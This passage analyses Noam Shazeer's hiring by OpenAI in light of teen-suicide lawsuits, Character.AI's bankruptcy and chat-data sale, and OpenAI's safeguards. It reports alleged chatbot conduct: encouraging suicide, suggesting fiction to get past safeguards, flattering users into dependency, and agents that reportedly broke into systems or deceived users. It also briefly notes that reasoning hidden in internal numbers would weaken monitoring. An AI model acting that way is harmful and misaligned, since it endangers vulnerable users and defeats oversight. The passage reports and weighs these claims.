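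His earlier history makes the case harder for the Raines, who have to show that ChatGPT was a cause of his death. The hundred referrals show that a safeguard was working in some sense, but also that the system detected the subject a hundred times and continued the conversation, so they help OpenAI less than they first seem to. The argument from the terms of use is the weakest, because safeguards exist for people like a suicidal 16-year-old, and forbidding users to be suicidal does not protect them.

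In both the ChatGPT and Character.AI cases, a boy talked about killing himself within a story. The Raines say that ChatGPT itself gave Adam the idea of using fiction, by telling him it could discuss suicide for a story. On Character.AI, fiction was the whole product, and Shazeer had treated that as a reason why a chatbot friend was safe to launch.

| | Garcia's case | The Raines' case |
|---|---|---|
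| Product | A companion chatbot playing a fictional character | A general-purpose assistant |
| How the boy began using it | Role play and conversation | Schoolwork |
| Executives sued personally | Shazeer and De Freitas | Altman |
| Main lines of defence | The output is speech; the app is a service, not a product; the company owed no duty to prevent a suicide | Adam was already suicidal; ChatGPT referred him to help; he misused it |
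| Position in June 2026 | Settled, with no finding of fault | Ongoing, with no finding of fault |

When Altman welcomed Shazeer, he was a defendant in a suit over a teenager's death, and Shazeer had recently settled another. Both sets of parents said a chatbot had become their son's confidant and come between him and his family. ChatGPT was not built mainly as a companion. If the allegations are true, that makes the resemblance more worrying, because it suggests that a chatbot can take on that role without a romantic persona.

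Adam's father and Garcia both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025. That autumn, OpenAI asked the family for a list of people who had attended Adam's memorial and for videos of the service. Defendants do look for witnesses who knew the person who died, and Adam's state of mind was in dispute. But the Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the request despicable, and it did not help OpenAI's reputation among people who already doubted its concern for users.

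### OpenAI's safeguards for teenagers

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit the day the Raines filed it, in a post about users in distress. The company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. This mattered because a lonely teenager's conversations are likely to be long. The company also promised that its newer model, GPT-5, would respond better to people in crisis, and that parents would get some control over their children's use.

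OpenAI introduced the parental controls at the end of September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, after which ChatGPT limits graphic content and sexual or romantic role play. The parent can set hours when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, or turn off its memory and voice. If OpenAI's systems detect signs that the teenager may be considering self-harm, a small team reviews the case and can alert the parent. These alerts address the failure the Raines describe, in which software detected the danger and nobody told the family.

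The teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, although the parent then gets a notice. A child who is hiding conversations may well refuse. Parents also need to know there is a reason to use the controls, and neither Sewell's parents nor Adam's knew what their sons were telling a chatbot.

Altman had promised stronger measures two weeks before the controls appeared. He wrote that ChatGPT would not flirt with users under 18 or discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. The rule would stop users the company recognised as minors from getting around its safeguards by presenting a request as fiction. If a teenager seemed to be in imminent danger, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them.

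To apply such rules, OpenAI had to know who was under 18. In January 2026 it began using a model to estimate users' ages from signals such as their stated age, how long the account had existed and the times of day they were active. Users classified as minors get the restricted version, and adults classified wrongly can prove their age through Persona, the company that checks selfies and documents for Character.AI. The system has the same weakness as Character.AI's because both depend on a model's initial estimate.

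Character.AI decided in October 2025 that minors should not have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI instead kept ChatGPT open to teenagers from the age of 13 and tried to make the conversations safer. There are good reasons for this, because many teenagers use ChatGPT for homework and would lose more than a fictional friend if they were banned. But it means OpenAI depends on its safeguards holding up over long conversations, where it had admitted they were weakest.

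These measures were all in place before OpenAI hired Shazeer. They give a baseline for judging any later change in how OpenAI treats teenagers, though a change alone would not show that he caused it.

### The other suits against OpenAI

On 6 November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits against OpenAI and Altman in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide, one of them a 17-year-old. The other three came from adults who said ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions or a mental breakdown. The lawyers argued, as the Raines had, that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early and made it agree too readily with its users.

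In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman from Connecticut, sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. Because Adams was not the user, a defense based on user misuse would address less of the claim.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Many of these people would have been unwell without ChatGPT, so the figures measure how often people in danger use it rather than how often it harms them. But with so many users in danger, a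 design fault that affects very few conversations could still lead to many lawsuits.

By June 2026, Harrison Dupré counted more than a dozen consumer-safety and wrongful-death suits pending against OpenAI. The article doesn't break down that total, but the cases described above account for nine. Those nine include claims over suicides, a killing and psychological injury, and most of the users involved were adults. Shazeer had no part in the events behind them, which all took place before he joined the company.

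## New lawsuits and Character.AI's bankruptcy, July to December 2026

On 13 August, eight weeks after Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI, the Oakland law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) filed another lawsuit against him, along with De Freitas, Character Technologies and Google, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The firm alleges that the characters' human-like design and simulated intimacy can make young users emotionally dependent and less able to tell fantasy from reality. It says the results can include addiction, depression, self-harm, sexual exploitation and psychosis.

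The firm also uses its announcement to advertise for clients. The announcement doesn't name the plaintiff or describe what happened to any particular child, so outsiders can't yet compare the case with Sewell Setzer's. The missing name doesn't weaken the claim, since families often sue anonymously to protect a child, as J.F.'s did in Texas.

The allegations are familiar, but the choice of court may matter. In Florida, the founders argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them, and Judge Conway never had to assess Shazeer's own conduct. The jurisdiction argument will probably fail in this case because the founders built Character.AI in California, where it had its headquarters. A judge may then have to decide whether the plaintiff has alleged any wrongdoing by Shazeer himself.

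The suit was two months old when Character.AI went bankrupt. Defendants in a federal case can have 60 days to answer a complaint, so the founders may have only just responded by then. Coverage of the bankruptcy mentions no ruling in the case.

### Why Character.AI ran out of money

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*, a Reuters report published by KSL. It planned to sell its assets, and to close the platform if no buyer wanted to run it.

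Character.AI gave several causes for its bankruptcy. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes its chief executive, Colin Adams, citing "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* instead reports that the company blamed high development costs.

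The figures in a declaration Adams gave the court support Law360's version. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for the technology site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny repeated the main numbers. The monthly averages for 2026 below are the January to August totals divided by eight.

| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 million |
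| Computing, 2025 | 10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about 7 million |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | about 2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 million |

After two years of cuts, computing still cost more per month than the company had ever earned in a month, so it would have lost money even without legal fees or salaries. The company had moved to cheaper chips, replaced its own models with openly available ones, and added advertising and in-app purchases. It described the loss of $8 to $9 million as an improvement.

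Koebler reports that, by the company's own account, its enormous legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but the business was unsustainable even without them. The published figures don't include the legal bill, but they give a rough upper limit. Computing and pay came to about $9.5 million a month in 2026. If the company was earning $5.3 million a month, its highest ever, and still losing $9 million, all its other costs, including lawyers, came to about $4.8 million. If it was earning less, those costs were smaller. The estimate mixes an August loss with eight-month averages and might leave out one-off payments such as settlements, but it suggests that the company spent less on lawyers than on computing.

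The lawsuits could also have hurt the company beyond its legal costs. Its ban on open-ended chat for minors affected about a tenth of its users. Large AI companies also lose money on their products, but they can raise more or draw on advertising profits. A start-up sued over several deaths would have found it harder to attract new investors. Many employees left because, in the company's words, they "began questioning Character's long-term viability".

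The company also blamed its bankruptcy on the loss of its founders. Stenlund (2026) writes in *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish article that draws on Reuters, that Google recruited them instead of investing in the business. Harrison Dupré (2026) calls the $2.7 billion that Google paid a lifeline in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Most of that money apparently went to shareholders, including Shazeer, so it helped the company much less than the figure suggests. It is also odd that Character.AI complained about the deal, since it had agreed to it two years earlier.

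### Disney hires the staff

In 2025, Disney sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney characters without permission. By the time of the bankruptcy, Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. The licence is non-exclusive, like Google's, and doesn't include the app or users' conversations.

Disney had also hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, including its previous chief executive, and expected to pay them $180 million over three years, Stenlund reports. That averages about $900,000 a year each. The arrangement closely resembles Google's 2024 licence-and-hire deal.

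Disney was therefore promising the employees nine times as much as it offered the company. Creditors, including families with injury claims, share only what the company receives. An innocent explanation is that Disney is paying the employees for future work, and they were free to change jobs. But the states' attorneys general argued that the hiring had made Character.AI less attractive to other bidders, and the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog also objected to the sale process. The bankruptcy judge, Brendan Shannon, let the process go ahead at the end of October.

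The auction later drew rival bids for the platform, which somewhat weakens the states' argument. But the bids don't show what those bidders would have paid if the company had still had its engineers.

### A buyer one day old

A company selling itself in bankruptcy often arranges an opening bid, known as a stalking horse, that others must beat. Disney's $20 million was the stalking horse bid for the licence. Character.AI chose a $10 million offer from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bid for the rest, including the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' accounts.

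The firm was formed in Delaware on 13 November, a day before Character.AI picked it, and the company tried to keep the firm's backer secret. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Shannon accepted the opening bid on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration", Character.AI said the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The opening bid combined cash with a promise to take over some of Character.AI's debts,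 and the non-cash part of the winning bid may be similar. Immersive Holdings LLC will get the platform if Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase. Disney won its licence at the opening price.

The two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. The company's debts are larger, at more than $50 million according to Law360, and investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Garcia's lawyers had inferred in her complaint that Character.AI's real value lay in users' private conversations. The price casts doubt on that, because bidders who could have bought the adults' conversations together with the app, the brand and the models offered about as much as the lawyers thought the company spent in a month.

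Shannon must still approve both sales. He will hear arguments on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around 31 December.

### The dispute over users' conversations

On 14 October, two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court that they had unresolved concerns about safety and privacy, and reserved the right to oppose a sale. *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers in Character.AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the group as bipartisan. The group set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data.

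*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) compared the documents and found that the standard contract Character.AI offered to bidders on 5 November included none of the nine conditions. Under the contract, investigations or objections by attorneys general also would not count as a serious problem with the assets, so a buyer couldn't withdraw by claiming that the states' opposition was such a problem.

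The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November dealt with users at more length but gave them little lasting protection. In it, Character.AI made promises about users' consent, age checks and minors that expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period after closing. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the deal depended on a court order allowing the conversations to be transferred without asking users again. The order also had to free the buyer from liability for "any user interactions" before the sale, and could not impose duties that the buyer had not accepted.

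By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, all named in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They include Kentucky, as well as Florida, Colorado and New York, where families had sued. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) and *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* (Bell, 2026) report the states' two main complaints: that Character.AI had promised never to sell users' data, and that the sale would include explicit conversations with children. The attorneys general wanted any buyer to keep the company's original privacy promises, along with limits on passing the conversations on.

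Bankruptcy law partly supports the first complaint. A company that has promised customers not to hand over their personal information can generally sell it only in a way that fits the promise. For any other sale of the information, the court must appoint an independent privacy ombudsman, hold a hearing and weigh the circumstances, and it can't approve the sale if someone has shown that it would break other laws. But many companies' privacy policies make an exception for the sale of the whole business. If Character.AI's policy clearly did so, the states' argument is weaker than their slogan about never selling data suggests.

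Character.AI denied in its 2 December announcement that it was selling data to a data buyer. It said that users' information was moving with the platform so that people could keep their accounts and chat histories. It also said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs.

The exclusion is a real concession, since more than 2.1 million American accounts have a declared age under 18. But it would miss children who gave a false date of birth, unless the company's age-guessing model caught them. It is also worded to cover only people who are under 18 now. Someone who confided in a character at 15, in 2023, is an adult today, and those conversations would apparently move with the account. J.F., who was 17 when his parents sued in December 2024, is in that group.

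The sale also includes the AI models. Kentucky alleges that the company trained its model on children's conversations. If it did, leaving the accounts out of the sale wouldn't remove what the model learned from those conversations. Garcia had asked for such models to be deleted for much the same reason.

The company did not say what would happen to the minors' data excluded from the sale. Deleting it would protect the children's privacy, but a child's chats are usually the main evidence in an injury case. Families who have not yet sued, or don't know they have reason to, need someone to preserve the records after the company has sold everything else.

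### What happens to injury claims

A bankruptcy petition immediately halts most lawsuits against the company that files it. This rule, the automatic stay, keeps creditors from racing to seize the company's remaining assets. It would have halted the August lawsuit against Character Technologies two months after it began, and it bars new injury suits against the company without the bankruptcy court's permission.

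The pause that bankruptcy puts on lawsuits has an exception for governments enforcing laws that protect the public. Kentucky and Pennsylvania can therefore probably continue their cases against Character.AI and could obtain orders about its conduct. Kentucky could also get a ruling on how much the company owes in penalties, but it would have to collect the money through the bankruptcy like other creditors.

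Families with injury claims are paid only after lenders with collateral, the costs of the bankruptcy itself (including lawyers), and certain wages and taxes, in that order. They share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors, in proportion to the size of each claim. If $10 million remained for $50 million of such claims, a family with a valid claim for $5 million would receive $1 million. The cash from the sales is less than the company's reported debts, so ordinary creditors will probably not be paid in full, though the company may have other assets.

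A family must also prove what its claim is worth. Bankruptcy judges can't try injury or wrongful-death claims, so a disputed claim may need a trial in another federal court before the family can collect its share. Liability insurance may therefore be worth more to families than the company's own assets. Courts often let an injury case continue against a bankrupt company if the plaintiff agrees to collect only from the company's insurer. Character.AI's insurance coverage is not public.

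In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice (2026)*, the company said it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. In such a sale, the buyer gets the business without its old liabilities, and creditors make their claims against the sale money instead. This tends to raise the price, because few people would pay much for an app with an unknown number of lawsuits. If Shannon approves the terms that Smirks and Pangs wanted, a family whose child was harmed in 2024 couldn't sue the new owner, but the new owner would be responsible for its own conduct after the sale.

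There may be an exception for people who never had a fair chance to object. In 2016 a federal appeals court let drivers sue the reorganised General Motors over faulty ignition switches, despite a sale order meant to protect the new company. The court found that the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not told those drivers that the sale would affect their claims. A family that discovers years from now what a character told its child might make a similar argument, but it would have to show that Character.AI knew enough that it should have notified the family directly instead of relying on a public notice.

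### The founders and Google as remaining defendants

The automatic stay generally protects only the bankrupt company, so the August lawsuit can normally continue against Shazeer, De Freitas and Google, as can Kentucky's case against the two founders. Courts sometimes extend the stay to a company's officers, especially when the company has promised to cover their legal costs, because a judgment against them would add to the company's debts. The founders may well ask for such an extension, which is usually temporary.

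Because Character.AI has few assets left, plaintiffs have more reason to pursue the other defendants. Google could pay any plausible judgment, and Shazeer's estimated payout from the 2024 deal is more than ten times the combined value of the winning bids for Character.AI. But being able to pay doesn't make either of them liable, and both could blame Character.AI in its absence. In many states, a negligent defendant pays only for its own share of the fault.

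Creditors might also try to recover money paid to the founders under bankruptcy law, which allows a bankrupt company to reclaim some old payments to shareholders if they left it unable to pay its debts. The federal rule covers only the two years before the bankruptcy, which narrowly excludes the August 2024 deal, but state laws that the company can also use often cover four. Such a claim would be hard to win, because Character.AI survived for another two years and the payments may fall under an exemption for securities transactions. The coverage of the case doesn't mention such a claim.

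A release could also change who can still be sued. Disney and the employees it hired had negotiated protection from legal claims. Stenlund reports that Shannon let the sale go ahead but left that protection for a separate decision. No published account describes it as covering Shazeer, De Freitas or Google. The founders had left two years earlier and took no known part in the Disney deal, so they are probably not covered.

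Disney is also buying certain legal claims from Character.AI. Companies sometimes buy claims so that nobody can use them against the buyer or its new employees, and that may well be the purpose here. But Character.AI can sell or give up only its own claims, not a family's right to sue Shazeer. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the owners of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. The same principle would make it very difficult for the founders to use Character.AI's bankruptcy to protect themselves from the families' lawsuits.

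The families who settled in January may not be paid in full if Character.AI still owed them instalments when it filed for bankruptcy. They would have to claim the rest alongside the other ordinary creditors, unless Google or an insurer had agreed to pay it. Families who had received all their money by the spring are probably safe, because a bankrupt company can usually take back ordinary payments to creditors only if it made them in the 90 days before it filed. The settlement terms are secret, and there are no public reports of unpaid money. The company's formal list of debts might show whether any is owed, but it had not filed one by mid-October.

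### New suits against OpenAI

OpenAI, Shazeer's new employer, was also facing many more lawsuits by the autumn. On 2 September lawyers filed thirty complaints against the company and Sam Altman on behalf of students, teachers and a principal who were present during a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of seven other victims had sued in April. According to the authorities, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home in February 2026, then five students and a teacher at the school, and then herself.

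Bond (2026) reported for NPR, in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, that OpenAI's software flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for gun violence activity and planning, and that the company closed it. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had judged the first account a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Canadian police. They say the public relations team, under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators and that Altman ratified the decision.

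At least one complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman on information and belief. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it false and said that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that public relations played no role. Both sides accept that OpenAI knew enough to close the account, and Kwon's reference to an "original referral decision" suggests that the company considered going to the police. In the Raines' case, by contrast, nobody has shown that an employee read Adam's flagged messages. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the authorities. The plaintiffs must still show that a warning would have prevented the attack eight months later.

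On 14 October, the day the coalition of states first addressed Character.AI's bankruptcy court, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They were from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had been the first state to sue the company, in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. The complaints are better understood as the product of one investigation than of eight, but several judges will now consider the same claims and may disagree.

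The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe when they were not. Kentucky makes much the same argument against Character.AI. The states cite conversations that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions, or gave dangerous medical advice. They also say that OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate human emotion to build dependency, and that it collected children's data without proper consent.

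The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of keeping up a façade of safety. Their examples include its original non-profit status, a pledge of computing power for safety research that it allegedly did not keep, and app ratings that presented ChatGPT as suitable from age 12 or 13. The ratings are the closest parallel to the Texas families' case against Character.AI. If the states can prove that OpenAI broke its pledge, that would be evidence about its priorities, but it would be harder to connect to any user's injury.

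In the same week, a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's data, and Tech Justice Law, which had helped represent Garcia, filed four more injury suits in San Francisco with other lawyers. The group had already brought a dozen such suits against OpenAI in California, and the state's courts are handling many of them together.

Neither Bond nor Bernard and Hendrix mention Shazeer in their accounts of these cases. The events at Tumbler Ridge happened more than four months before he announced his move. Most of what the eight states describe also seems to predate his arrival, including the safety pledge and OpenAI's non-profit status. The possible exception is a group of claims that AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into computer systems or deceived their users. Those claims rely on recent admissions by OpenAI,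 and Iowa added a separate claim about how the company tests agents. Some of this conduct may have come after Shazeer arrived, but nothing public connects him to it, and his reported job is to design model architectures.

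## What a new employee's record says about a laboratory's safety

Nothing public connects Shazeer with the harms alleged in OpenAI's own lawsuits, so an objection to hiring him needs some other link between Character.AI's past and OpenAI's future. Critics could treat the hire as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders care about. They could also point to the power he may now have over products, or to what others in the industry may learn from his career. OpenAI's defenders can also argue from his past that someone who has seen a product fail this badly may know how to stop it happening again.

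### What the hire reveals about OpenAI

Harrison Dupré hints at this argument. A lab that put safety first would hesitate to hire the founder because of two children's deaths and a string of lawsuits, so a lab that hires him anyway probably puts something else first. The reasoning is sound, but its strength depends on how much less likely a lab that puts safety first would be to hire him than one that doesn't. Some invented figures illustrate this.

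Suppose an observer gives even odds that a lab puts safety first. The observer believes that such a lab would make this hire 60 per cent of the time, and that any other lab would make it 90 per cent of the time. Now imagine 200 labs, half of which put safety first. Sixty of the safety-first labs make the hire, and so do ninety of the others. Safety-first labs account for 60 of those 150 hires, or 40 per cent, so the observer's confidence should fall from 50 to 40 per cent. Written out with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the calculation is:

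(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40

Only the ratio between the two percentages matters. If safety-first labs would make the hire 20 per cent of the time and the others 30 per cent, the observer's estimate would still be 40 per cent. The figures are all invented. The table varies them and also shows what the observer should think if the lab turns the candidate down.

| Invented case | Safety-first labs that would hire | Other labs that would hire | Confidence after a hire | Confidence after a refusal |
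|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Nearly every lab would hire | 95% | 98% | 49% | 71% |
| The job includes authority over teenagers' products | 10% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

If nearly every lab would hire Shazeer, an observer learns almost nothing about OpenAI from the hire. A refusal would be much more informative because it would be so unusual. One can therefore consistently think that the hire is weak evidence against OpenAI and that OpenAI passed up a good chance to show it was serious about safety.

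Nearly every lab would probably hire Shazeer. Google spent heavily to get him back and kept him in a senior job after families had sued him, and Axios describes labs placing extraordinary value on the few people who can direct AI research. But this evidence mostly shows what labs in general do. Judging OpenAI's safety from the hire also requires knowing what a lab that put safety first would do, and it is hard to find an undisputed example of one. No published account of the move mentions whether Anthropic, which has a comparatively good safety reputation, tried to hire him or decided against it.

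The result also depends on where the observer starts. With the original percentages, an observer who began at 80 per cent would fall to 73 and one who began at 20 would fall to 14, so they would still disagree about OpenAI almost as much as before. There is also a risk of counting the same evidence twice, because someone who already distrusts OpenAI for competing so hard for talent has allowed for some of what the hire shows.

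Evidence about how OpenAI decided to hire Shazeer would be more informative about its safety than the hire itself. If its leaders ignored objections from the staff responsible for teenagers' safety, confidence in the company should fall much further. If OpenAI questioned Shazeer about Character.AI and limited his role, it acted much as a careful lab might.

A pattern of similar hires would also be some evidence about a laboratory's safety. Axios mentions that Barret Zoph, who left the start-up Thinking Machines in January over "alleged misconduct", rejoined OpenAI and by June was leaving again. This may suggest that OpenAI is willing to hire people despite allegations against them, but nothing connects the allegation against Zoph with product safety, and OpenAI's managers could judge him from their own experience because he had worked there before.

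### His power over products

Whatever the hire shows about motives, it could make OpenAI's products less safe if Shazeer makes bad decisions about them. Some general evidence suggests that individuals matter. Research on enforcement actions by more than 50 US federal agencies found that chief executives affect how often and how seriously their companies break the rules, especially for non-financial offences. Shazeer was chief executive of Character.AI, but at OpenAI he works on model architecture, according to eWeek. If he doesn't decide who can open an account in that role, he can't repeat a decision to let 12-year-olds in.

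That reply is strong, but a person's influence can extend beyond their job description. Altman had wanted to work with Shazeer for ten years, so colleagues may well listen to Shazeer on subjects outside his job.

A model's architecture also affects safety, though not in the ways the families complained about. Labs look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a new design let the model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, labs would have less to read. There is no public evidence that Shazeer is working on such a design. If he were, his old preference for releasing a product before solving all its problems would be relevant.

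How much one person's preferences matter depends on who can stop a release. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. It reports that OpenAI's leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews the risks of new models, and recommends removing this power. The group can therefore restrain an architecture researcher only if the leaders back it, and it would be even less able to restrain Shazeer if he became one of them.

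Giving that group a firmer veto might do little for a lonely teenager, because the group is mainly concerned with severe dangers such as help with making biological weapons. The people who set ChatGPT's rules for minors would need their own power to delay a release. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled safety staff on a different kind of decision, whether to call the police. OpenAI denies this. If a court accepted the plaintiffs' account, who can overrule whom would seem a more urgent question than who designs the models.

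OpenAI has safeguards that, as far as outsiders know, don't depend on Shazeer's approval. It told the Future of Life Institute that it can quickly withdraw a model worldwide, and that it did so in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. It also said that since GPT-5.3 its pre-release testing has included "dynamic" tests of how its models handle mental health. The tests are more reassuring than the ability to withdraw a model, since the public was already using the flattering version when OpenAI withdrew it.

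The argument from power would be much stronger if Shazeer ran a consumer product or joined a committee that approves launches. It would have almost no force if OpenAI said publicly that he had no such authority and gave its safety staff a veto that its leaders couldn't override.

### Whether he learned from failure

The argument for the hire is that Shazeer knows things few others do. He may know which filters failed, what the company could see in its usage figures, and what age checks would have cost. American aviation encourages people to share this kind of knowledge. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential NASA system can usually avoid a penalty, because the authorities would rather hear about a mistake than punish it. By the same logic, an industry that shuts out everyone connected with a failed product loses what they know about the failure.

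But people don't automatically learn from failure, and there is no public evidence that Shazeer learned anything about safety from his. He hasn't published an account of what went wrong at Character.AI. He could even have learned the wrong lesson, since he released a product quickly and apparently became very rich from it.

Much of what OpenAI could learn from Character.AI is already public. The lawsuits give reasons to check users' ages and to take talk of suicide seriously even when it is part of a story, and OpenAI had announced measures on both before it hired Shazeer. He could still add useful detail, such as early signs in the data that a user is becoming dependent on a character.

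Shazeer's silence is weak evidence either way while the Kentucky case is open, since the state's lawyers might obtain even a private memo to his new colleagues. He may have drawn the right lessons and kept them to himself, or shared them only inside OpenAI. Outsiders have no reason to give OpenAI credit for those lessons until there is some sign that he has shared them there.

A detailed account from Shazeer after the Kentucky case ends would be much stronger evidence than a general expression of sorrow, especially if it covered what he knew about young users and which of his decisions he regrets. It would also help if OpenAI's safety staff could point to a change they made on his advice.

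### The message to the industry

Megan Garcia has complained that the founders keep getting opportunities. Those opportunities could also influence other people building companion chatbots, who can see what happened to Shazeer. If they conclude that a careless launch leads to a fortune and then to two of the best jobs in the field, they have less reason to be careful. This argument is harder to answer than the others because it doesn't depend on what OpenAI intended or what Shazeer does there.

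One answer is that Shazeer has faced consequences. At least seven lawsuits have named him personally, one of them since his move to OpenAI, and many people now associate his name with a child's death. Another is that OpenAI alone couldn't have changed the message much, because he already had a senior job at Google. A career penalty deters people only if most employers impose it. Rival labs that agreed not to hire someone could well be breaking competition law, so each would have to decide alone, knowing that a competitor might benefit.

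Studies of financial scandals show that employers sometimes impose heavy penalties. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) followed all 2,206 people whom US authorities identified as responsible in 788 enforcement actions between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93 per cent had lost their jobs, and most of those had been explicitly fired. Some would have changed jobs anyway, but ordinary turnover can't explain so many firings. About 28 per cent also faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences averaging 4.3 years.

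The authorities had singled out everyone in that study, while no court or regulator has found Shazeer responsible for anything. He had also left Character.AI before anyone sued. The comparison therefore does not show that he was treated leniently.

Karpoff and colleagues also found that managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more, and this may be the most useful result for Shazeer's case. Shareholders are the victims of false accounts and have some power over who runs the company. The children who used Character.AI had no such power, and its shareholders made a lot of money from the Google deal, so the usual pressure to remove a manager was missing, even if the harm was greater.

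Later research on misreporting casts more doubt on deterrence. If the authorities catch only about a quarter of cases, as some researchers have assumed, more than half of the perpetrators studied could rationally have expected to gain from misreporting.

A company's misconduct can also lower the later pay of former employees who were never accused of anything. *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?* (Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim, 2017) used an executive search firm's records on 2,034 executives who changed jobs. Some had worked for a company that committed financial misconduct after they left, and nobody had implicated them in it. These executives were paid less in their next job than comparable people, after allowing for previous pay and other characteristics. The penalty was larger for finance executives, for those who had held more senior positions,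 and where the misconduct was recent.

The penalty varies slightly between versions of the research. The Week's *Executives at scandal-stained companies get paid less* gives the 2016 figure as nearly 4 per cent and says that some hiring managers would not even meet such candidates. Radical Compliance's *The Salary Penalty for Misconduct* (2018) gives 4.6 per cent or more for a later version, in which about 18 per cent of the placements involved a tainted former employer. InvestmentNews' *Your pay could suffer in the wake of your company's corporate scandal* puts the loss for finance executives at about 10 per cent. Boris Groysberg, one of the researchers, told InvestmentNews that the study was really about "innocent bystanders".

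Shazeer was running Character.AI when both children died, so he is not a bystander in that sense. A closer comparison may be with financial advisers who left a job over their own misconduct. InvestmentNews describes research from the universities of Chicago and Minnesota in which 44 per cent of these advisers found work at another firm within a year. They tended to take 10 per cent pay cuts and move to less desirable firms. But nobody has shown misconduct in Shazeer's case.

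Shazeer is also harder to replace than a typical finance director, because very few people have his record in AI architecture. His pay at OpenAI is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the lawsuits reduced it. A reduction of 5 or even 10 per cent would hardly matter to someone with his estimated wealth, and would do little to deter a founder hoping to do as well.

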